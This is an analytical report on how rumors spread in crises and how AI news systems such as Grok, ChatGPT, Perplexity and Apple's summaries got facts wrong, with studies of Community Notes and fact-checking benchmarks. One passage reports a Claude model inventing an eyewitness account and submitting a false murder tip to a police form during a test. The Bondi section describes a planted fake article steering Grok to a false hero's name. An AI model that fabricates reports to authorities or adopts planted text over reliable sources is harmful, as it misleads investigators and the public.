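Suppose a politician says for months that the other party will steal an election. A voter then posts a photo of discarded envelopes outside a polling place with a worried question. An influencer shares it as evidence of fraud, and the politician cites the public's concern. The envelopes are real and the voter is sincere. The politician never had to invent a specific false claim, because supporters who had accepted the frame went looking for examples. A fact-checker can explain the envelopes, but by then other supporters have probably posted other pictures. Starbird has in mind starting points like Donald Trump's claims that Democrats were planning to steal an election, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund calls unsubstantiated.

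Arif's 2020 dissertation, *Troubling Matters*, connects this to the older research by examining how people linked to governments exploit the sensemaking that ordinary users do in good faith, and how they mix their activity with genuine online activism. Some campaigns also encourage people to be suspicious of everything. This complicates the usual advice to question one's sources, because a person who doubts every source equally has no reason to accept a correction.

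CREST's *Soft Facts*, a study of the aftermath of four terrorist attacks, unexpectedly found Russian-linked accounts posting hostile messages while posing as people with different political views. This shows that manipulators turn up quickly after attacks, but not how much they shape public discussion.

### Which picture fits which crisis

A rumor is best explained as an honest mistake when the event is sudden, the question has one answer, and most people trust whoever can answer it. The WestJet and Lakemba rumors fit this description, and so do most of the earthquake and storm rumors. A prompt statement from the right organization can end such a rumor, and the main problems are delay and old posts.

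Participatory disinformation describes contested events better, especially elections, where the story exists before the event, the officials who could correct it are the people accused, and prominent figures have something to gain by keeping it going. *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (Shin, Jian and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 330,538 rumor tweets and found that rumors on Twitter were seldom corrected. They circulated among followers with similar views, so a correction from outside the group had little chance of reaching them. That was four years before Starbird's team began to map disinformation campaigns, which suggests that political rumors had resisted correction for some time.

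The Boston Marathon bombing produced both kinds of rumor. The false-flag rumor drew on an existing story and on distrust of the official source, while the rumor that wrongly named Sunil Tripathi as a suspect did neither. In an interview, the host of WPSU's *Crowdsourcing Reality* (2026) called the Tripathi case participatory disinformation. "Participatory misinformation" would be more accurate. Many people took part, and journalists with large audiences gave the claim authority, but there is no evidence that anyone set out to deceive, and the rumor collapsed once the FBI named the real suspects.

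The shift in Starbird's work from honest confusion to organized deception surely reflects, in part, a real change in the world, since she and others have documented campaigns that did not appear in the early data. But her team also moved from studying bombings and sieges to studying elections, where participatory disinformation is easier to find. *Beyond Information* (Lutz, Prochaska and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper by researchers at more than ten institutions, Arif and Starbird among them, puts participation at the center of its explanation of propaganda, hate speech and false claims. For a flood or a plane in trouble, the older account, in which people try to work out what is going on and sometimes get it wrong, may still explain most posts.

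## 2024 to 2026: false names and stale denials from AI news systems

After the stabbings in Southport, England, in July 2024, people wanted to know who the attacker was, and a false name spread. The rumor was partly a mistake, but it also fit an old story, since many of those who spread it already blamed migrants for violent crime. Riots followed. People and a news website spread the name without help from a chatbot, but AI news systems have since made errors under similar conditions.

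### Southport, July 2024

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, killing three girls and injuring several others. Merseyside Police arrested him but could not name him, because the law protects the identity of defendants under 18. Contempt-of-court rules prevented the release of other details, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs. Police and prosecutors discussed releasing information about his religion but did not.

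Within hours, people on X were falsely claiming that the attacker was Ali Al-Shakati, a Muslim asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on an "MI6 watch list". (MI5, not MI6, handles terrorism inside the UK.) The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, traced these details to an X user who had shared a screenshot from LinkedIn (*From rumours to riots*, 2024). In the screenshot, a man who said he was the parent of two children at the class called the attacker a "migrant".

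Channel3Now, a website that collects crime stories, then published the name in an article. Tariq (2024), in *Southport stabbing falsehoods spread on social media*, found that the site's post on X falsely credited the police with confirming the name. The article's picture seems to be from a different stabbing, in London. Accounts with large followings cited Channel3Now, and Russian state media repeated the claim.

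Accounts differ on where the name started, as they do for the false accusation of Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing. Tariq and ISD found that small social media accounts used the name before Channel3Now did, while the earliest example in Logically Facts' *No, the Southport attack suspect was not an illegal immigrant* is Channel3Now's article. A woman accused of writing the first post told the BBC that she had seen the name in an earlier post, which has since been deleted.

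Some people suspected a Russian operation, partly because Channel3Now's YouTube channel had old videos in Russian. For the BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots*, a reporter tracked down people connected to the site and found what looked like a business making money from crime news. A man who said he spoke for its management said the site had bought the channel from a Russian seller and called the false name "an error, not intentional". Most of the site's stories were accurate.

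A data void is a search topic on which little reliable material exists yet, so one bad page can dominate the results. The suspect's name was a data void on the evening of July 29. News outlets could not legally print the real name, so any page that gave a name gave a wrong one. An AI news system that searched the web that evening could have found an article attributing a false name to the police, and no page with a different name. To answer correctly, it needed to report that the police had not named anyone.

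The police announced around midday on July 30 that the name was wrong. By 3 p.m., X had over 30,000 mentions of the name from more than 18,000 accounts, although ISD's count doesn't separate people spreading it from people denying it. Automated recommendations also spread the name. X listed it as "Trending in the UK", and TikTok was still suggesting a search for "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" about nine hours after the police denial. TikTok told the MPs that it removed the suggestion on the evening it appeared.

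That same evening, a crowd attacked the mosque in Southport, and more than 50 police officers reported injuries. Riots broke out in other towns. On August 1 a judge allowed the press to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff and would turn 18 six days later. The judge said that secrecy was letting others "spread misinformation, in a vacuum". The riots continued for days after he was named, whereas in Boston, naming the real suspects had ended the rumor about Tripathi within a few hours.

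It is hard to say how much the false name contributed to the riots. The MPs concluded that online activity played "a key part" and cited an estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X in 12 days. But when reporters for TBIJ's *Did Russian disinformation fuel the Southport protests* (2024) interviewed people at a protest, none mentioned Ali Al-Shakati. Most wrongly blamed illegal migration for the murders. This fits Starbird's argument about frames, because people who had accepted that explanation did not need the name. The interviews covered only one protest, though, and some interviewees may have seen the name and forgotten it.

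### Apple's notification summaries, December 2024

From late 2024, AI news systems produced false statements of their own about attacks and arrests. Journalists and watchdog groups recorded these errors but did not count the correct answers that the same systems gave on the same days, so the cases can show how errors arise but not how often they occur. Many of the cases involve Grok, partly because it replies in public on X, whereas a wrong answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, who may never notice the mistake.

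The first prominent case came from an iPhone feature that automatically summarizes and groups notifications, which Apple launched in the UK in December 2024. Within days, a summary under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione had shot himself, the BBC reported. Mangione was under arrest for the murder of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. The notification combined three stories, and the other two summaries were accurate, according to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*.

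It is unclear how the model made this mistake because the wording of the original BBC alert is unknown, according to heise's *False information from Apple Intelligence*. A related error is easier to explain. The same feature shortened an accurate New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* includes both examples. As Willison understands it, a small model running on the phone writes the summaries. The model receives the alerts and not the articles, so it has little to check its wording against.

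The BBC complained, and Apple declined to comment. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. This prevented more such errors but didn't correct the false summary for people who had already read it. Nobody could reply to it, as people do with a false tweet, because each copy appeared on a private screen.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025. While the gunman was still at large, people on X asked AI accounts whether the reports were true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) records several wrong answers.

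Some AI systems denied that Kirk was dead. On September 11, the day after he died, the X account of the AI search company Perplexity told a user that a tweet seemed to contain misinformation because Kirk was "still alive". In replies to posts with video of the shooting, Grok called the footage edited or staged satire and wrote that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". These answers are stale denials because they rejected a true report in favor of outdated information. A failure to search could explain them, since everything written before September 10 described Kirk as alive. NewsGuard doesn't report what either system searched for, so they may also have searched and given more weight to older pages.

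Another answer named the wrong suspect. A rumor claimed that police had identified the suspect as Michael Mallinson, supposedly a Democrat from Utah. When users asked about it, Grok called Mallinson the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, told The New York Times that he lived in Toronto and had been there during the shooting.

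The rumor had already named Mallinson when Grok replied with sources that appeared to confirm it, which probably made readers more confident in the rumor. Channel3Now had done the same by falsely stating that the police had confirmed the Southport name.

Google's search summary also gave false information about Kirk, stating that Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies of the country, had listed him in 2024. NewsGuard searched the database and did not find him. Pro-Kremlin accounts then cited the summary as evidence that Ukraine had marked Kirk as an enemy. A Google spokesperson said that the summary broke the company's policies, that Google was acting on it, and that most searches on the topic returned accurate answers. Neither X nor Perplexity replied to NewsGuard.

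### The Bondi Beach shooting, December 2025

On Sunday, December 14, 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, who owned a tobacco shop, wrestled a gun from one of them and was badly hurt. On X, Grok repeatedly gave the credit to a man who does not exist, "Edward Crabtree". Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reported enough detail to reconstruct most of the error:

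1. On the day of the attack, someone registered the web address thedailyaus.world and hid their contact details behind a privacy service in Iceland. The address resembles the name of The Daily Aus, a real news outlet for young Australians that had no connection to the site.
2. The site published an article in which Crabtree, an IT professional, disarmed the gunman. It included invented quotes from his hospital bed. The only other article that opened was a sham story about a climate summit.
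3. A post on X that praised Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam went viral, and two users took offense. One asked Grok for the real name of the hero. Grok answered correctly that it was Ahmed.
4. The second user gave Grok the text of the fake article. Grok then posted that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and was in line for the Cross of Valour, an Australian bravery award.
5. The false name appeared in other conversations. In one, Grok told a confused user that the hero was Crabtree. In another, it mentioned him to someone who was asking about a children's book.
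6. Users corrected Grok repeatedly on Monday, and its answers gradually improved, although some still named Crabtree. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and traced the false story to the fake site.

The data void explains only part of this error. Few pages about the hero existed in the first hours, which made a new site more visible. But correct information was available to Grok, which had already given the right name. The error came after a second user added the planted text to the conversation, and Grok's next answer relied on that text instead of the reporting behind its earlier answer. A tester who asked Grok only once, before the planted text was added, would have recorded a correct answer.

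The low casualty figures in Grok's false answer could have raised doubts. Its post reported 4 dead and 11 injured, while the final count was 15 dead and 42 taken to hospital. But early casualty figures are often too low, so these would not have proved the article false. The website's age would have been a better warning.

It is unknown how the name reached other conversations. Grok may have found the fake site by searching, or picked up the name from posts on X, possibly including its own earlier replies. Some users may also have repeated the trick, since Information Age saw several other accounts feed Grok misinformation, with mixed results. xAI, the company behind Grok, answered the magazine's questions with what appeared to be an automatic message: "Legacy Media Lies."

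Grok's other errors about Bondi came mostly from misidentifying photos and videos. It described the video of Ahmed tackling the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). It said a photo of Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN among other sources. It also identified another scene from the attack as footage of Cyclone Alfred, which had struck Australia earlier that year, but changed that answer after a user pressed it to look again.

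Grok also told users that a genuine photo of a survivor with blood on his face was staged or fake. People who believed he was an actor shared the reply as evidence. Some also shared an AI-generated picture of someone applying fake blood to his face, which seemed to confirm Grok's false claim.

People made similar mistakes without AI. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at first told journalists that the man who took the gun was Jewish. An innocent man in New South Wales shared the name Naveed Akram with one of the alleged gunmen, and social media accounts spread his photo as the attacker's. CBS News picked up the claim. His case is the closest parallel at Bondi to Tripathi's, and neither the Herald nor Information Age connects it to a chatbot.

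### The capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Within hours, the magazine WIRED asked several AI systems about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims the reader had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

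WIRED called such answers expected, because a model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). They gave ChatGPT the same prompt on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had made different decisions about whether to search.

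Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. Software called a router decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context. Companies do not publish how their routers work. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources, which could have left the answer dependent on old data. A question about an American raid to seize a president probably resembles questions about hoaxes. If so, the router could be most likely to skip the search when the news is most surprising, which is when a search is most needed.

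The Tow Center's explanation is the most plausible one, but it rests on one prompt tested at two times. OpenAI may also have changed the router in between, and far more articles about the raid existed by January 5. Republic World (2026) ran a separate test at about the same time, in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity correctly confirmed the capture while ChatGPT treated it as speculative. ChatGPT's answer therefore still seems to have depended on how or when someone asked. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a personal blog post, describes a chatbot insisting that Maduro was still president and in Caracas, but this is weak evidence because it covers one conversation with an unnamed system.

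The Tow Center researchers argue that a company that advertises live search is responsible when the search doesn't happen, and that telling users to expect old answers puts the burden on people who can't see the router's decision. A reader could have noticed the words "as of late 2025" in Perplexity's answer, but the rest of it told the reader to distrust the true reports, as a mistaken correction would.

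### Cases from the second half of 2026

In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims, including claims about wars. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on those claims. A data void cannot fully explain errors that continued after a correction was online. The models may have failed to find the correction, or found it and not used it. Full Fact chose claims that were already circulating as misinformation, so its results don't show how often the models would be wrong about ordinary news.

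A month later, Grok repeatedly told users that an altered photo from a White House dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photo, and Microsoft's Copilot found too little evidence to decide, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). The dinner was not a crisis, but the case shows that whether users are told a fake is real can depend on which chatbot they ask.

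In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This happened during a test on July 18, not in answer to a news question. Claude had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was the police site's tip form, which Claude filled in and submitted. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* that the tip contained an invented eyewitness account.

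The website recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost three months later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Euronews' *US police criticise Anthropic after Claude AI submits false information* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

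The tip did no known harm, but it points to a risk that arises when AI news systems can do more than answer questions. Official confirmation depends on the police sorting real evidence from false. After an attack like the Boston bombing, investigators have to go through large amounts of material from the public, and software that can fill in forms could add invented witness accounts to it. Nobody has reported this happening during an attack.

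### Where the errors arose

An error can start at any step in producing an answer, from deciding whether to search to writing the text. Outsiders can rarely be sure which step failed because companies don't publish the searches behind an answer, so the table separates the best-supported cases from the doubtful ones.

| Step | What went wrong | Best-supported case | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
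| Deciding whether to search | The system answered from old data | ChatGPT on Maduro's capture | Perplexity on Maduro; Perplexity and Grok on Kirk's death |
| Gathering material | A planted page supplied the answer while reliable pages were scarce | Grok on "Edward Crabtree" | Google on Kirk and the Ukrainian database |
| Matching material to the event | The system used material about something else | Grok on the Bondi footage and the photo of Ahmed | None |
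| Writing the answer | The system stated something as fact that its source did not establish | Apple on Netanyahu's "arrest" | Apple on Mangione; Grok on Mallinson |

The Crabtree error doesn't fit its row perfectly, because the right name was already available when a user supplied the false article. The Mallinson error could also belong to the gathering step if Grok found posts on X that falsely cited CNN, since it would then have repeated an invented source instead of inventing one.

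Fixing one of these errors can make another more likely. If ChatGPT had searched the web for every question about current events, it would probably have confirmed Maduro's capture. But a chatbot that searched for the Southport suspect on the evening of the attack could have found Channel3Now's article and repeated the false name. Excluding websites registered in the past few days would have kept out thedailyaus.world, but not Channel3Now, which was already running before the attack. That rule also would not have stopped a user from pasting the fake article into a conversation with Grok.

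Checking whether the credited source had published the claim would have caught the errors about Mallinson and the Southport name, since neither CNN nor Merseyside Police had said what the posts attributed to them. It would not have caught "Netanyahu arrested", because the Times had published the headline being summarized. Catching that error requires comparing the summary with its source, which is possible even before anyone knows the facts of an event.

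## 2025 to 2026: AI assistants as correctors of rumors

The assistants that spread false names after the Charlie Kirk and Bondi Beach shootings also tell many people that a rumor is false. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to check a claim, sent to Grok and a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025.

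The main argument for using AI assistants to correct rumors is that they could shorten the time between a rumor and its correction. WestJet took 40 minutes to deny that one of its planes had been hijacked, and that was the fastest response Andrews and colleagues had studied. An AI assistant is available on Saturday evenings, can respond without a manager's approval, and can answer in many languages.

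Using an AI assistant to correct a rumor may also spare people some abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that challenged false claims on topics such as vaccines and elections. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 replies that people wrote themselves drew a personal attack, while none of the 50 that used Grok did. But some of the Grok replies only asked whether a claim was true, which is less likely to provoke an attack than contradicting it.

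### How Community Notes chooses its notes

X already had a correction system when it added Grok. In Community Notes, volunteers called contributors write notes on posts and label each post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't choose which notes to show by the number of helpful ratings alone, because a large group with one political view could then get any note it liked shown.

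Instead, the software looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict each rating:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The software uses past ratings to estimate f_u and f_n, which represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is high when the two viewpoints match. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms, and X shows the note if i_n is high enough.

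Suppose that a helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and μ is 0.2. Raters are equally generous and belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Note A gets 90 helpful ratings from one camp and 10 unhelpful ones from the other. The formula fits these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3. Note B gets helpful ratings from 70% of each camp, which gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5. Note B therefore scores higher, although 90% of Note A's raters liked it. (The real software also penalizes large values of i_n, so it credits a note with general helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain the ratings.)

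This method makes it hard for one side to take over the system, but most notes never appear. X displayed 10% of the 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024 and later removed 30.2% of those, so people who opened the posts afterward may have seen no correction. Notes can be removed because the software keeps updating their scores as ratings arrive. Once a note is visible, contributors whose views differ from its author's tend to rate it more negatively, which can push its score back down.

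X has tried to direct contributors to the posts that most need notes. Since July 2024, users with a verified phone number can request a note, and X alerts the most experienced contributors when a post has at least five requests. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Request a Note* that only 6.3% of the requested posts had received five requests by May 2025.

### Speed and reach

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, compared the timing of the two systems. They randomly sampled Grok's replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and matched each with the question that prompted it, for a total of 169,137 exchanges. Grok's median reply came 2.68 minutes after the question. Among posts that eventually got a displayed note, the median wait for the note was 21 hours.

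These figures overstate Grok's speed advantage because the 21 hours are counted from the original post and the 2.68 minutes from the question. People who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of 6.03 hours after it appeared, later than for any other kind of request. Measured from the post, the median lag is about six hours for Grok and 21 for Community Notes. That is an improvement, but if half of all retweets come within an hour, as the study cited by Starbird and colleagues found, much of the spread is over before Grok replies.

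The six-hour figure isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because it covers many posts that never got a note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) measured both systems on the same posts in January and February 2026. By then, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. On the 968 posts with a displayed note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and 5.7% of the notes were visible before that question.

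Among these posts, 45.5% of those that attracted any note, displayed or not, already had one before the first question to Grok, and the median gap between the first note and the first question was half an hour. Most of the delay in displaying notes seems to come from waiting for raters who usually disagree to agree, rather than from contributors being slow to notice the posts.

Few people see Grok's answers. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A displayed note appears on the post itself, where every later reader can see it, but Grok's reply is usually buried in the thread, so it mainly informs the person who asked, who already had doubts. FEMA's rumor page had the same weakness during Hurricane Sandy. Some replies reach large audiences, and small audiences add up across more than a million replies, but most people who see a false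 post probably never see Grok's reply to it.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the researchers Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the next three months. But three months is a short basis for a projection, and Community Notes was already in gentle decline. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a note, and they call the two systems complementary. However, their comparison between posts could not detect a decline across the whole platform.

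The two systems are also beginning to overlap. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, which people then rate. Indicator found that these programs wrote an average of 11% of all displayed notes in December and about 18% in early January 2026. The programs can speed up the writing, but their notes still have to wait for ratings.

### How often Grok is right

Bobek and colleagues did not check Grok's answers. They cite a study by Renault and colleagues, in which professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the posts and Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time. Wack and Warren cite the same project for a figure of 57.9%. Both figures are correct, because they come from different versions of the paper. Rand announced the paper in February 2026, and a September 2026 version, titled *Fact-checking using AI*, uses a larger sample of posts.

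| | Early version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The early version of *@Grok Is This True?* reported that Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less than they agreed with one another, by 9.5 points. The revised version reduces that gap to 1.4 points, which changes the conclusion. More than half of the reduction came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

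The fact-checkers rated each post as true, false or uncertain, so if Grok called a claim uncertain and a fact-checker called it false, that counted as a disagreement. The figures therefore don't mean that Grok was wrong about two posts in five. On these posts, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional would have, which could mean that Grok is a competent checker or that the posts were too ambiguous for the test to separate good checkers from mediocre ones.

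The early version also reports that Grok and Perplexity gave the same post opposite ratings, one true and the other false, 13.6% of the time, so what users learned about those posts depended on which account they tagged. In its survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. If mistaken AI answers are similarly persuasive, errors like those after the Bondi shooting could do real harm.

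### Requests to confirm true claims

People who ask Grok about a post are often asking about something true. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 replies. They dropped cases where the questioned post had been deleted or was itself a reply, leaving 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and rated 51.4% of those true.

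That figure depends on Grok's judgment. As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model assess 600 of the exchanges without seeing Grok's answers. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" ratings and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two AI models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker support than human checking. About a quarter of the requests also looked like jokes or rhetorical questions, but removing them raised the true share only to 53.2%.

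Community Notes does little to help someone who doubts a true post. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts, and its scoring code allows only notes that call a post misleading to appear. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, but X displayed none. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X stopped scoring confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often said the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed scoring them and, according to its documentation, plans to let them earn helpful status.

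Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren calculated that 39 organizations rated as true 8% of the claims they checked. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and found the claim true in 73.7% of its checks. The low share elsewhere probably reflects which claims fact-checkers choose to check.

During a disaster or an attack, confirming a true report can be as useful as denying a false one. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 165 people. Social media posts claimed that footage of the attack came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh began tracing the videos within hours and linked key footage to the school.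 Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings to people who asked.

### Whether a published correction reaches the answer

Grok mentioned Factnameh, a small fact-checking site, three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on April 8, it had mentioned the site 560 times, in 17 languages. This is good evidence that a small fact-checker's work can reach people through an AI assistant within a day. But ASL19, the site's publisher, counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the figures don't show how often Grok missed or contradicted it. The total is also tiny compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ found on the first day of the war.

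Full Fact ran a more direct test. From February 2026, the charity put neutral questions to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 just before publishing its fact-checks, and checked the answers again afterward. Some errors disappeared after publication, but several models still gave misinformation.

Full Fact tested the models through an API, the connection that software developers use, and OpenAI objected to this method. The objection matters because a model used through an API may not search the web unless the developer turns search on, and without searching it can't use a new fact-check. But testing through an API doesn't always make a model look worse. In the early version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok account on X did.

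Even with search, models don't always make good use of fact-checks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Web search helped only moderately, although the answers were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries helped much more, which suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle. Part of the problem is that some fact-checkers block AI crawlers. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations did so and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

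Chatbots seem to do better with established propaganda. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Crises and ordinary days

Most of these numbers come from ordinary days. Bobek and colleagues sampled every kind of exchange with Grok in spring 2025, and only 9.5% were about war. Renault and colleagues covered eight months of requests, mainly about politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren covered two months that included the capture of Maduro and the first day of the Iran war, but they didn't analyze either event separately. Their results for all posts about war and geopolitics were close to the average: 50.8% were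 rated true and 3.0% had a displayed note. PolitiFact's claims were mostly old. Full Fact's test included a war, but the charity began testing only when it was about to publish, after the first hours had passed.

Evidence from actual crises is less encouraging. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which tested chatbots on false claims every month, found that they repeated the claim or gave no answer 40% of the time in June and 25% in July. NewsGuard suggests that the rate was higher in June because there was more breaking news, and events moved faster than the fact-checks that chatbots could find. Two months of data can't establish this explanation, but it fits the data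 voids after Southport and Bondi.

Demand rises at the same time. Users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times on February 28, 2026, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. On March 5, Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to check posts with it. None of these studies timed Grok's answers against the official denial of a single rumor, as Andrews and colleagues did for WestJet's tweets.

A fast answer early in a crisis also relies on whatever had been published by then, and the person who asked gets a better one only by asking again. In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users appeared just once, although a random sample misses some repeat questions. The early reply can stay in the thread, where someone may mistake it for current information hours later, as happened with old tweets during the Dutch broadcaster siege.

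## How automated news answers have been tested since 2013

Measuring how often an AI news system fails requires a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have built such tests since 2013, first for programs that summarized disasters and more recently for chatbots.

The early tests came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors. TREC's organizers give every team the same data and task and score all the results the same way. Three of their tasks dealt with emergencies.

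### Temporal Summarization, 2013 to 2015

In this task, programs read a stream of web pages in the order they had appeared and picked out sentences to send to a reader. They could not use information from after the moment they were simulating. The task covered 46 events over three years (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023, *CrisisFACTS*), and the 15 used in 2014 included the Boston Marathon bombings. It was an early replay test, which feeds a system the reports of an event in their original order and checks its answers at successive times.

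To decide what a good summary should contain, assessors read every edit of the Wikipedia article about an event. They listed the facts it added, each with the time of the edit, and ended up with 76 for Boston. They then matched the programs' sentences to those facts. Aslam, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *TREC 2014 Temporal Summarization Track Overview*, give the formula for penalizing lateness:

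credit = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(delay / 6 hours)

The organizers measured delay from the Wikipedia edit to the program's sentence. A sentence sent at the moment of the edit earned a credit of 1, one sent six hours later earned 0.5, and one sent a day later earned about 0.16. A sentence sent six hours before the edit earned 1.5. The organizers then multiplied this credit by the importance of the fact.

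Only the first sentence to report a fact earned credit, and the organizers divided a program's total credit by the number of sentences it had sent. If a program sent five sentences that reported five equally important facts on time, its average credit was 1. If it then repeated each sentence, the average fell to 0.5. Padding also lowered the average, because words that matched no fact counted as extra sentences. The official score combined this average with the share of facts covered.

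The penalty for sending too much worked well. One program in 2014 sent an average of about 66,000 sentences per event, which made it the fastest entry but put it last overall. The penalty for lateness was much weaker. For the 2013 floods in eastern Australia, one program sent its first sentence three hours after the start and another waited 86 hours. The slow one scored 0.099 and the fast one 0.053, though someone deciding whether to leave a flooded house would have preferred the fast one. Aslam and colleagues acknowledged that their measures were much less sensitive to lateness than to precision or coverage, and they revised the timing rules for the final year.

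The rules had no separate penalty for a false statement. A sentence that matched no fact counted as irrelevant, so falsely naming Sunil Tripathi as a bomber would normally have lowered a program's score no more than an off-topic sentence of the same length. If a Wikipedia editor had briefly added a false claim, the assessors might have listed it as a fact, because they worked from the edits rather than the finished article.

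In 2013, its first year, the TREC Temporal Summarization track had a second task, which NIST describes as tracking changes in important details such as the number of deaths. *ZZISTI at TREC2013 Temporal Summarization Track* (2013), a paper by one of the teams, lists the other details as injuries, displaced people, financial impact and locations. In 2014 and 2015, teams were asked only for sentences.

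### Incident Streams and CrisisFACTS, 2018 to 2023

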